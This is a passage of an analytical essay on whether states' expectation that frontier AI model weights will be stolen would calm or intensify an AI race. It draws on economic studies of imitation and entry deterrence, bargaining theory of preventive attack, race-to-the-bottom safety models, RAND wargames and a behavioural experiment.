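These models leave open how large the spillover is and how long it takes. Mansfield and his colleagues studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, legal imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 per cent as long. The figures came from actual imitations for 34 of the products and from the innovators' estimates for the other 14, which nobody had copied yet.

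The cost of imitation varied widely between products. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovator had spent. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that outsiders could not easily get. Competitors copied 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. The companies estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, or about 30 per cent in prescription drugs.

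Information leaks faster than imitators can use it. In a survey of 100 American companies, Mansfield found that competitors generally learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new one worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas took to appear in other companies' work. The most common lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

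A theft of weights within months would be faster than these lags, though not drastically faster than the year that Mansfield found. The costs differ more. Mansfield's imitators had to do their own research, build prototypes and equip factories, while a thief of model weights mainly needs chips. An AI leader could therefore have an unusually short lead over rivals who can copy its work at unusually low cost.

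In the Yale survey, published in 1987 as *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Richard Levin and colleagues asked about 650 research managers to rate ways of protecting an invention from copying. The managers rated lead time above patents for both products and manufacturing processes. They rated secrecy above patents for processes, which a company can keep inside its factory, but below patents for products, which a competitor can buy and take apart. An AI model that customers use over the internet is more like a process, because they never receive the weights, though a competitor can still learn from its outputs.

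The managers' confidence in lead time suggests that companies expect to lose their secrets and plan to profit before that happens. Mansfield's data also suggest this. Companies regularly introduced products that others could copy for two thirds of the cost, mostly because they thought a few years without imitators would be enough.

### When copying spurs research

Some economists doubt that spillovers reduce research as much as the simplest models imply. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, in *Innovation and Learning* (1989), argued that a company can use other people's discoveries only if its own researchers understand them. They called this ability absorptive capacity. Companies build it by doing research, so a company with more to learn from its competitors may have reason to do more research itself.

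A thief needs less absorptive capacity to run a stolen model than to improve it. A state that plans to do both therefore has reason to maintain a serious research programme of its own, which its rival could easily mistake for an attempt to win the race.

The other argument, about the leader, starts from Arrow's observation that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer, because its new product partly replaces a profitable old one. Suppose a monopolist earns 60 from its current product and would earn 100 from a better one. It gains only 40 by inventing the better one, whereas a newcomer would gain the full 100. If a rival copies the current product and eliminates the profits from it, the former monopolist would also gain 100 from the better one.

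Copying can thus push a leader to innovate to get away from its competitors. Philippe Aghion, Christopher Harris and colleagues modelled this in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001). Companies in their model innovate hardest when they are level with a competitor. A little imitation nearly always speeds up progress because it brings companies level more often, but too much slows it down because a company that pulls ahead does not stay there long enough to profit.

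With the numbers above, the leader's gain from inventing the next product depends on how much of that product's value it expects to keep. Suppose a rival has already copied the current product. If the leader expects to keep 70 of the 100 from the next one, it gains 70 by inventing it, more than the 40 it would have gained as a secure monopolist. If it expects to keep only 30, it gains less than 40. An AI leader therefore has more reason to work on its next model if its current one has been stolen, but less if it expects the next one to be stolen too. Its incentive to race is strongest when it has lost one model and believes it can protect the next.

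### Winning a lead and using one

All of these models describe how much a company will invest in getting ahead, not how fast it will exploit its lead once it has one. Expecting to be copied can make a company invest less in getting ahead but exploit a lead faster.

Suppose a company invents a machine that 100 customers will each buy once, at a profit of 1 per machine. One production line makes five machines a month. A second line costs 20 and doubles the output. Once a rival copies the machine, later sales earn no profit. The example ignores interest.

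| When a rival copies the machine | Profit with one line | Profit with two lines | Better choice | Most that the research was worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 80 | one line | 100 |
| After 10 months | 50 | 80 | two lines | 80 |
| After 2 months | 10 | 0 | one line | 10 |

If nobody will ever copy the machine, the company has no need to hurry, because a customer it does not serve this month will still be there next month. But if a rival will have a copy in ten months, the company loses every customer it has not reached by then, so it pays for the second line. The prospect of copying also reduces the value of the invention from 100 to 80, so a company that foresees it will not do the research if it would cost 90. A company that has already spent the 90, perhaps because it expected to keep its secret, will build the second line and hurry.

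If the rival will have a copy in two months, the company does not hurry, because the second line would not make enough machines in that time to pay for itself. With these numbers, hurrying is profitable if the lead will last between four and sixteen months. Similarly, in the bargaining model, a theft that left too little time to turn an AI model into military strength removed the reason to attack.

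The two decisions also influence each other. A second line raises the value of an invention that a rival will copy in ten months from 50 to 80, so a company that can exploit a short lead quickly has more reason to compete for it. The claim that expected theft makes a lead hardly worth having is therefore weakest when a leader can do a great deal in a few months, which may also be when the danger that it will use the lead violently is greatest.

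An AI leader should feel the most pressure to hurry with uses of its model that a rival could block once it had a copy. An intelligence agency that plans to use the model to break into a rival's networks may lose its chance once the rival can find and close the same security holes. A company that wants to use the model to design a new drug can probably still do so next year, even if a rival has a copy by then.

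### What companies do before a rival arrives

Companies sometimes know that their lead will soon end, because a patent is expiring or a competitor has started to move into their market. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied airlines in this position in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008). Once Southwest, a low-cost airline, operated at both airports on a route but did not yet fly between them, it was much more likely to start flying that route soon. The established airlines cut their fares significantly on those routes before Southwest began flying them.

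Goolsbee and Syverson found that the lower fares brought in more passengers, which fits the idea that the airlines wanted to win loyal customers while they still could. An airline that did not care about loyalty would have earned more by charging high fares until the last day. The airlines used their advantage to get something they could keep after it ended, much as the United States used its atomic monopoly to build an alliance.

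Drug companies sometimes do the opposite. *Strategic Entry Deterrence and the Behavior of Pharmaceutical Incumbents Prior to Patent Expiration* (Ellison and Ellison, 2011) examines drugs that lost patent protection between 1986 and 1992. In medium-sized markets, companies were more likely to cut advertising just before the patent expired than they were in very small or very large ones. Advertising a drug creates demand that generic manufacturers can then supply, so cutting it makes the market less attractive to them. Companies did not need to deter competitors from very small markets and could not keep them out of very large ones.

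The airlines and the drug makers both acted before the competitor arrived, but only the airlines spent more to strengthen their position, probably because they expected to keep more of the benefit after their lead ended. A loyal passenger stays with the airline, while a doctor who has learned to prescribe a drug may prescribe the copy. By the same reasoning, an AI leader that expects theft should hurry to repair its networks and sign up customers, but be less eager to make final improvements to a model that a rival is about to take.

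Companies also spend money to delay competitors. Mansfield notes that an innovator may change its prices to discourage imitators if copying is cheap. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022) describes other economists' models of companies that protect their profits with costly efforts to slow down the next innovator. For a state, such efforts could mean better security, export controls or sabotage.

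This evidence supports the idea that companies behave differently as the end of a lead approaches, but not that they generally rush. The companies studied also had a good idea of what was coming. An airline could see Southwest open an office at the airport, and a drug company knew when its exclusivity would end. A company that fears a secret theft has no such warning.

### Where states differ from firms

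Courts and police limit what companies do to each other, but no comparable authority limits what states do. An airline that fears a competitor can cut fares, but it can't attack the competitor's planes. Most ways a company exploits a short lead also benefit someone else, usually its customers, whereas a government in the same hurry could launch an attack. Studies of companies may therefore be a fair guide to how strongly the prospect of losing a lead affects a decision, but they are a poor guide to how much damage the decision will do.

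States also care more than companies do about relative power. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, complete copying in both directions raised both companies' profits, and neither minded that the other had gained. When two states have a territorial dispute, a gain for one is often a loss for the other. *Military Technology Races* (Vally Koubi, 1999) accordingly models weapons research as a race in which each state's position relative to its rival matters.

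A copied weapon can also leave its inventor worse off than if nobody had invented it. If imitators take all the value of a company's product, the company loses what it spent on research, but a state may also be attacked with the weapon it invented. Suppose a state gains 100 if it alone has a new weapon, loses 100 if only its rival has it, and loses 20 if both have it, because both are then in greater danger. If the state is sure that its rival will steal the weapon, it expects to lose 20 by building it, whereas it would lose nothing if the weapon never existed.

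The state may still build the weapon. If it holds back and the rival develops the weapon alone, the state loses 100, assuming it cannot steal from the rival in turn. With these numbers, it should go ahead if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance of that. A company in the same position would have less to fear, since it usually loses only customers when a competitor succeeds. A state that expects theft has no hope of a lasting lead, but it still fears being the only one without the weapon. That fear weakens only if the state expects to copy the rival's work as well. It may grow if rivals can hide what they have built. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find that hidden progress makes restraint harder for AI companies too.

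Camacho and colleagues model two countries that divide their resources between weapons and goods for consumption, and that can each seize part of the other's output. They analyse what happens when the lagging country gets better technology, and find that the results depend on what the technology is good for.

If the shared technology only helps to produce civilian goods, the lagging country makes more goods and fewer weapons, because making weapons now means giving up more consumption. The leader arms more, because there is now more to seize, but it always gains from sharing. If the technology helps to produce both goods and weapons, both countries arm more. The leader can then end up worse off, especially if it was far ahead and property is very insecure. In those conditions, it prefers to keep the technology to itself, even when sharing would make the two countries richer in total.

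A general-purpose AI model belongs in the second group, because the same weights can help write business software or plan a military campaign. Camacho and colleagues also expect copying to hurt a leader most when it has a large technological lead over a hostile rival. The same theft might do little harm to a leader that is only slightly ahead or has only minor disputes with the rival. The harm depends as much on how much the rival could take by force once it has the technology as on how much of the technology it could steal.

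## The argument that expected theft calms an AI race

Economic models suggest that companies often race less hard when they expect to be copied. The argument that expected theft would calm governments too runs as follows:

1. A capable state can steal the weights of a leading model, and developers will not be able to stop it soon.
2. A rival that keeps stealing never falls far behind.
3. Only a large lead lets one state dominate another.
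4. A state therefore gains little by racing, even if it comes first.
5. A rival therefore has little to fear from the leader, and less reason to attack it.

The conclusions about racing and attack don't cover what a leader will do with a lead it already has. The first is about how much a government will invest, and the second is about how afraid a rival will be.

### What the published versions assert

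*Against racing to AGI* makes this argument up to the conclusion about racing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. Supporters of a race expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. According to the paper, AI may instead improve in many steps, none of them decisive. A state with AI at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Dominance would require a large gap, and theft is one thing that could keep the gap small.

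The paper attaches two conditions to this. First, security must stay roughly as it is. The paper rates AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five keeps out a well-resourced state's best efforts, and says a quick fix is unlikely to raise it to four or five. Second, thieves can catch up only "provided they are also sufficiently skilled at using and further improving the model". A footnote suggests that AI may supply some of that skill, for instance by helping to host the stolen model. The discussion of theft sets no condition about computing power, though a thief with few chips could run few copies.

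The paper treats sabotage and missile strikes on data centres as further ways to stop a leader. It does not claim that theft makes an attack less likely.

*The Manhattan Trap* comes closer to the conclusion about attack, because it describes theft as something a rival might do instead of attacking. It describes a dilemma for the United States in which rivals may keep up with an American project to build superintelligence if spying works, and may use force if spying fails. This could imply that poor security protects the leader from attack, though the paper does not say so, and a rival with good spies might attack anyway. The paper expects stolen weights to cancel only "some of the lead", and does not make this depend on the thief's skill or chips. It adds that extreme security could backfire, since a project concentrated in a few guarded places is easier to destroy in a single attack.

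The paper also describes a danger in the outcome that is supposed to calm the race. A rival that expects to win has less reason to attack, but it will expect to win only if the race is very close. Both states would then put almost all their AI resources into winning, leaving no time for safety.

Neither paper goes on to infer that a leader expecting theft will be in less of a hurry to *use* its lead, and this does not follow from the lead being worth less. In the earlier example of a company with a new machine, the prospect of a copy in ten months made production more urgent even though it made the invention less valuable.

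### How far theft changes the decision to race

*Against racing to AGI* scores the possible outcomes for a state that must choose between racing and holding back. Higher scores are better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4, lowered to 3 | 1 |

With the original payoff of 4, racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper lowers that payoff to 3 because theft, sabotage and gradual progress make a decisive advantage harder to reach. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

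That is true only in a strict sense. With the lower score, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. A government that saw even a small chance of the rival racing would still race. The paper warns against reading much into the exact numbers, but the ranking of the outcomes alone produces this result. Its argument for restraint therefore needs the separate claim it makes later, that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

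The scores also leave out what a state that holds back can gain from theft. If it can steal the racing state's model, it should score more than 0. Suppose it scores 2. Holding back is then better than racing if the rival races, and just as good if the rival holds back. This makes the calming argument much stronger, but only for a state that is confident in its own spies, as China might be. An American government that expected China to steal from it, and did not expect to steal from China, would still expect to score 0 if it held back while China raced.

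### The first-strike objection

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also starts from weak security but concludes that there is a "digital first-strike" incentive. The article attributes this incentive to weights being easy to steal, an advantage that may be irreversible, and governments' inability to see how far a rival has got, because the work goes on inside commercial data centres.

The article does not define this incentive, but it resembles first-strike instability more than window pressure. It applies to both sides, and each has reason to fear that the other will move first. It does not depend on a leader being about to lose its lead, because two states whose model weights could not be stolen would face the same pressure if they could not see each other's progress.

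Elsewhere the article relies on the same premise as the calming argument. It cites figures published in 2025 showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and it calls racing folly because rivals will have caught up before a winner can use its lead. Moving first can still give a state an irreversible advantage, but only if the state gains that advantage before its rivals catch up. A lead of a few months is plenty if using it takes a week, but worth little if using it takes a year. The article and the calming argument therefore agree about theft but differ over how much a state can do before it happens.

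The article gives one example of window pressure, again from the fictional *AI 2027*. As their lead over China narrows, American officials in the story draw up plans to take over the data centres of weaker American companies and even to bomb data centres in China. This shows only that the story's writers expected a shrinking lead to make a government more aggressive.

### Do both sides expect the theft?

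Expected theft calms both states only if the leader expects to lose its model and the rival expects to get it. If only the leader expects the theft, it may hurry to use its model, while the rival, which doesn't expect its spies to succeed, is as frightened as it would be in any other race. If only the rival expects the theft, the leader keeps racing, confident in its security, and the rival waits to steal the result.

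Governments cannot easily correct such a mismatch. If the rival announced that its spies would steal the next model, the leader would look for the spies. If the leader announced that it expected its next model to be stolen, the rival might suspect the leader of trying to trick it into slowing down.

A defender of the calming argument can reply that the two sides need not agree exactly. Outside experts have published their low opinion of AI companies' security, and both governments can read it. *The Manhattan Trap* also assumes that states are well informed, because an uninformed state would have no reason to race. But that assumption concerns what superintelligence could do, which a government can know without knowing who has access to its computers.

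The reply is more convincing about investment than about fear. A government that expects to steal research results can spend less on its own research, then spend more later if its spies fail. But if its safety depends on those spies, it has to worry that the leader will catch them at the worst moment. Stalin's spies had served him well by the end of 1945, but there is little evidence that this made him feel safe while he waited for his own bomb.

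### Does a stolen copy keep the rival close?

For the calming argument to work, the thief needs to stay close enough that the leader's advantage is not decisive, but it does not need to catch up fully. How close it stays depends on how fast AI is improving.

In a hypothetical case, a state needs to be 15 levels ahead to dominate its rival. The leader's AI improves by one level a month. The rival steals the newest model every six months and takes three months to deploy each copy at scale. The rival's best deployed model is therefore three to nine months old, and the rival is never more than nine levels behind. If AI then speeds up AI research and the leader gains two levels a month, the rival falls up to 18 levels behind before each new copy is ready, which is enough for the leader to dominate it even though the theft continues at the same rate.

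This leaves out the rival's own research, which a stolen model could also speed up. The condition about skill in *improving* a stolen model matters because a rival with that skill can close part of the gap itself. If it could only run the model, it would depend entirely on the next theft.

*Against racing to AGI* considers the possibility of such an acceleration, which it calls an intelligence explosion. It argues that even then, a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the AI, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason for a leader not to want a sudden lead, but it would do little to calm a rival, because the rival has at least as much to fear from an AI that nobody controls as from one its enemy controls.

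The paper also mentions reasons other than theft to expect a small gap. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which makes pushing ahead harder than catching up, and a rival can learn from the leader's models by distillation. If these keep the rival close, both sides may already be calm, and the prospect of theft would do little to calm them further.

### What the leader can do first

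The calming argument is weakest if the leader can do something irreversible before a rival obtains the stolen copy. *The Manhattan Trap* is especially vulnerable to this objection because it assumes that superintelligence would immediately and dramatically shift military power, enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The paper accepts this assumption from supporters of a race to show that racing is self-defeating even if they are right about the technology.

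On that assumption, a copy stolen a month after the leader finishes may come too late. Spying protects the rival only if the rival gets the research early enough to finish at about the same time as the leader. A rival that is unsure it can do this still has reason to attack before the leader finishes, even if it has spies inside the project. The United States could then suffer both outcomes in the paper's dilemma, first the theft and then the attack.

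*Against racing to AGI* gives a better reply, which is that power may not shift so suddenly. It cites research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. Building them takes time, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. If this is right, a few months with a better AI model would not win a war, so the bargaining model would give the leader no reason to start one.

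A cyberattack does not need factories. The paper points out that cyberattacks have seldom severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between states that are good at them. But people planned and carried out most of those attacks, so the record is weaker evidence about what a leader could do in a few months with a model that finds and exploits security flaws by itself.

The calming argument is therefore most convincing if AI brings military advantages slowly. But in that case a short lead is not very dangerous, so the two states have little need for theft to calm them. If AI brings a large advantage suddenly, a short lead is much more dangerous, and a later theft does little to reduce that danger.

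### A narrower lead and safety

Even if expected theft makes war less likely, it could make AI development more dangerous. A developer that is barely ahead of its rivals may feel it has no time to test its systems, as it would with a larger lead. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the precipice*, as one in which developers may sacrifice safety to finish first.

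A simple example with invented numbers shows how the size of the lead could matter. Two developers are racing to finish a powerful AI system. Each can finish a month sooner by skipping a month of safety work, but each month skipped adds 10 percentage points to the risk that its system causes a disaster for both. Finishing first without a disaster is worth 100, and a disaster is worth 0. The leader sets its schedule, and the rival then decides whether to skip enough safety work to overtake. The leader skips just enough safety work that overtaking isn't worth the risk to the rival.

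| Leader's lead | What the loser gets if the winner's system is safe | Safety work the leader skips | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 20 | none | 0% |
| 4 months | 20 | 5 months | 50% |
| 2 months | 20 | 7.5 months | 75% |
| 2 months | 80 | none | 0% |

If the lead is four months, for example, the leader skips five months, so the rival would have to skip nine to draw level. Its system would then have a 10 per cent chance of being safe, which is worth 10. Staying behind is also worth 10 (half of 20), so the rival gains nothing by overtaking.

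A theft in the middle of the race shortens the lead, so the leader cuts more corners on safety. But if the loser also expects to copy the winning system, losing is less bad. In the last row, losing is worth 80 instead of 20, and a leader only two months ahead can do all its safety work. The effect of theft on safety therefore depends on what the winner can do before the copy arrives. Theft is most dangerous when the winner can do something irreversible in that time, because it then shortens the lead without making defeat less frightening.

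The leader may also not know whether a theft has already shortened its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled how incomplete information about developers' differing capabilities affects how much they invest in safety. Suppose that in the invented race the loser gets 20, and the leader was eight months ahead but fears a theft has cut its lead to two. If it skips nothing, it gets 100 if there was no theft and 16 if there was, because the rival then overtakes. If it skips 7.5 months, it gets 25 either way. It should skip nothing unless it is about 90 per cent sure of the theft, so a leader that merely suspects one may stay careful.

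Fudenberg and Koh's own model supports a more hopeful view of a narrow lead, because their race has no finish line. Each of two companies earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does, and each can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe grows at a steady rate. Whenever the better company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

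If the leader's AI is exactly as advanced as safety knowledge allows and its rival is a little behind, the leader can race ahead, or it can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does and let the rival catch up. In one of the paper's examples, the rival is behind by a tenth of what a company gains in one period at full speed. Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader. Waiting is worth 0.340 if the rival keeps racing after it draws level, so the leader races. But if both companies continue at the safe pace once they are level, waiting is worth about 0.370 by the paper's formulas, so the leader waits.

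By the same formulas, waiting is less attractive to the leader when the gap is wide. With these numbers, the leader's profits stagnate while the rival catches up. If the rival is more than about 0.3 behind, the leader would rather race forever than wait, even if it trusts the rival to slow down after catching up. A theft that narrowed the gap could therefore make the leader more willing to slow down, which is consistent with the calming argument.

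Whether the companies slow down also depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low enough, they cannot sustain a safe pace at all. If it is high enough, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

A theft may not create the trust this requires. The model doesn't include theft, but in it, companies facing medium levels of risk can keep to the safe pace only if each finds out soon enough what the other has built. If safety knowledge grows half as fast as a company can develop AI at full speed, a company that secretly works at full speed for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. A rival that secretly runs and improves a stolen AI has the same chance to pull ahead, so a leader that suspects this has less reason to wait for it.

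### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and analysed data for 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one in five chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, which the players split if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For someone who chose Unsafe in every round, this risk was 10,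 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players could see each other's past choices, risk and position.

Both predictions that the researchers registered in advance failed. People did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The estimates imply that this nearly doubled the odds of choosing Unsafe for a player who was level and had just chosen Safe.

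The finding in the title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). It also depended on the player's last move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with a larger lead.

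If being ahead does make people more careful, that is mildly reassuring about a leader whose lead is secure. But players in the experiment could not steal, and a leading player could lose the lead only if the opponent visibly moved faster. A leader that fears theft is ahead now but expects to lose its lead soon. It might behave like the players who were ahead or like those who were falling behind, and the experiment doesn't show which. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

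The tendency to match an opponent's risks is more relevant. A leader that expects a thief to run the stolen model without safeguards may decide that its caution is pointless, even while it is ahead. In a closer test, experimenters would warn the leading player that the opponent might suddenly catch up in any round, then see whether the leader speeds up before that happens.

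## RAND's scenarios of preventive attack over advanced AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) finds that war over AI is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. An AI leader that expects its lead to be stolen may be in the more dangerous of these two positions, since it has something nobody else has and expects to lose it.

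### What would make a state attack

The study draws on the bargaining theory of Fearon and of Bas and Coe. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. It examines how rapid progress towards AGI would affect relations between states, and does not cover the engineering.

RAND later published a version of the study, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes at length. It names four variables that affect the risk of a preventive attack:

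- what kind of shift in power the state expects, including how large, fast and lasting it would be
- how well the available preventive measures would work
- what they would cost
- whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger

One unfavourable answer can rule out an attack. Even a government that expects a huge shift in power has no reason to attack if the attack would fail or end in nuclear war.

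Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios in which these pressures could lead to an attack. They mainly compare preventing a rival's monopoly with preserving one's own. The table applies the four variables to a state that fears a rival's monopoly and to a monopolist that fears theft. Its entries are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Variable | State that fears a rival's monopoly | Monopolist that fears theft |
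|---|---|---|
| Shift in power | Only a forecast, since nobody has AGI yet | Leaders have seen what AGI can do, but a theft would normally leave them facing an equal |
| Would an attack work? | It could delay the rival by destroying data centres | It could destroy the computers that would run a copy, but not retrieve the copy |
| Cost | Possible nuclear retaliation | Possible nuclear retaliation, which leaders may believe AGI can prevent |
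| Is conflict inevitable? | Depends on what the state thinks the rival would do with AGI | The spying itself may look like proof of hostile aims |

A monopolist might be more willing to attack because it has AGI to help it and has seen what the technology can do. It is unlikely to dismiss AGI as science fiction, though *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that less experienced governments will.

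However, an attack is less likely to work against theft than against a rival's own research, because a hidden copy of what was stolen can survive it. The finding about monopolies therefore applies most clearly to a leader that fears its rival's research. If the leader fears theft instead, the finding applies only if destroying data centres would stop the rival from using what it stole.

### From war to attack

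The working paper's main finding was that preventive *war* was more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this finding but refers to preventive *attacks* instead of war, and describes its scenarios as cases of preventive military action. Both versions rate only the probability of war as low.

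An attack may not lead to a war. A state might destroy one data centre without its rival retaliating. So although war is unlikely, limited strikes could be much more likely. The restraints that held back Truman's America are least likely to prevent strikes of this kind.

The finding is also a ranking, and the abstracts give no numbers for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 20 per cent chance that some state gets a monopoly on AGI, and a 10 per cent chance that a monopolist attacks to keep it. The overall chance of such an attack is 2 per cent. If the chance of an attack to prevent a monopoly is 1 per cent, and one in five of either kind of attack leads to war, the chance of war is 0.6 per cent. But once a state has a monopoly, the chance that it attacks is 10 per cent. The risk could therefore be low for the world today but much higher for a leader that already has AGI and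 expects it to be stolen.

Specialists disagree about how low the risk is. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place another 2025 article by Burdette and colleagues at the low end of published opinion. They place *Superintelligence Strategy*, which predicts that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, at the high end. No state has ever had AGI, so there are no past cases that could settle the disagreement.

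Whether leaders would launch a preventive attack depends largely on what they believe about AGI. Clark points out that this creates a dilemma for government advisers, because telling leaders that AGI will transform the world may help them prepare for it but also gives them a reason to attack.

### A lasting advantage that a thief can end

According to the RAND version, an attack is most likely if national leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and "durable first-mover advantages". Theft would probably make the advantage less durable and a rival therefore less likely to attack. For the AI leader, the effect depends on which part of the advantage lasts.

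The leader is under the most pressure to attack if its monopoly on AGI will be short but could bring permanent gains. If the monopoly is secure, the leader has no need to attack to preserve it. If neither the monopoly nor the gains would last, an attack achieves little. Expected theft shortens the monopoly without necessarily making the gains less permanent.

Patell and Guest give a formula for whether a rival will attack before the United States gets a decisive advantage. The Americans intend to show restraint, but there is a probability p that they will turn aggressive once they have the advantage. If they do, the rival loses V. If the rival starts a preventive war, it loses c. The rival holds back if pV is no larger than c.

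Suppose V is 100, c is 20 and p is 0.4. The rival expects to lose 40 by waiting, so it attacks. Now suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance of stealing the model before the leader acts, in time to protect itself. Its expected loss from waiting falls to 0.4 × 0.4 × 100, or 16, so it holds back.

Patell and Guest also examine whether the leader could promise not to use its advantage to threaten its rivals' survival. States usually keep such promises partly because others can punish them later for breaking them, but a state that expects to dominate forever need not fear punishment. The American public might also accept a broken promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

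Expected theft could make the promise easier to believe, because a leader that will face an equal again within a year has to consider how that equal will respond to a broken promise. Patell and Guest note that reassurance may need to last only until the strategic situation changes, for example because the rival catches up. The reassurance would still fail if the leader could leave the rival unable to respond before then.

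### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND has also run exercises in which people play a government facing such decisions. In these "Day After AGI" exercises, participants receive news of a crisis that threatens American security and marks a step towards transformative AI. One person plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion. The participants work out what the crisis means, consider options from their staffs, and recommend a response to the President. In at least one exercise, they formally played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the President in a crisis.

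*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a two-turn scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold it believes represents AGI, and asks for direct government support.

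Participants disagreed about how much it would matter if China developed AGI first. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response that would require cutting short the government's usual procedures. Participants' beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

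Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who stressed the safety risks were more willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

Participants often recommended nonaggressive measures such as more investment and looser energy regulation, and some wanted to give AI companies access to government data, including classified data. Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI gave a durable advantage. An official who expects theft would need that answer more than other officials would, and would have less time to wait for it.

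The exercise is weak evidence for a link between belief and advice, though the link is plausible. It was run only six times, and nobody assigned some groups to believe in a first-mover advantage and others to doubt it. A participant who already wanted to confront China may have argued that moving first was decisive in order to justify it. Participants also knew that nobody would die if their advice was bad. Girven, who has worked on the series, writes that the goal "is not prediction but preparedness".

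The scenario does not test how participants would respond to expected theft either. It begins with a Chinese programme to build AGI, and its crises come from how close each country seems to be to succeeding. Participants who were sure that China would soon steal the American system might have been calmer, or they might have wanted to act before the theft.

Running more games would not remove these problems. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, another exercise about AI futures, played over four years. They too stress that races are destabilising and that cooperation matters, but their lessons come from the experience of the facilitators, who also shaped what the players saw.

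*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a formal model, which can isolate the effect of a first-mover advantage better than a group discussion can. In the model, two countries each decide whether to accept greater risk to speed up their work on AGI. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B.

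Suppose that speeding up raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent, and that the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 10. If A is 100 and B is 20, the better chance is worth a quarter of the difference, or 20, so the country speeds up. If B is 80 because the loser can steal AGI, the better chance is worth only 5, and the country does not speed up. This example supports the calming argument about investment but, like the economic models of research races, does not show how the winner would use its lead.

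### What an AI lead buys in war

The aggressive advice makes sense only if a lead in AI would bring large military gains. RAND's Jim Mitre raised that possibility in March 2025, when he told a Senate committee that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through a sudden "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025).

Fearon doubts that AGI would give a state the power to attack a nuclear-armed rival safely. He argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy almost every weapon on the first attempt, with no way to test the plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks,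 or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon thinks even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

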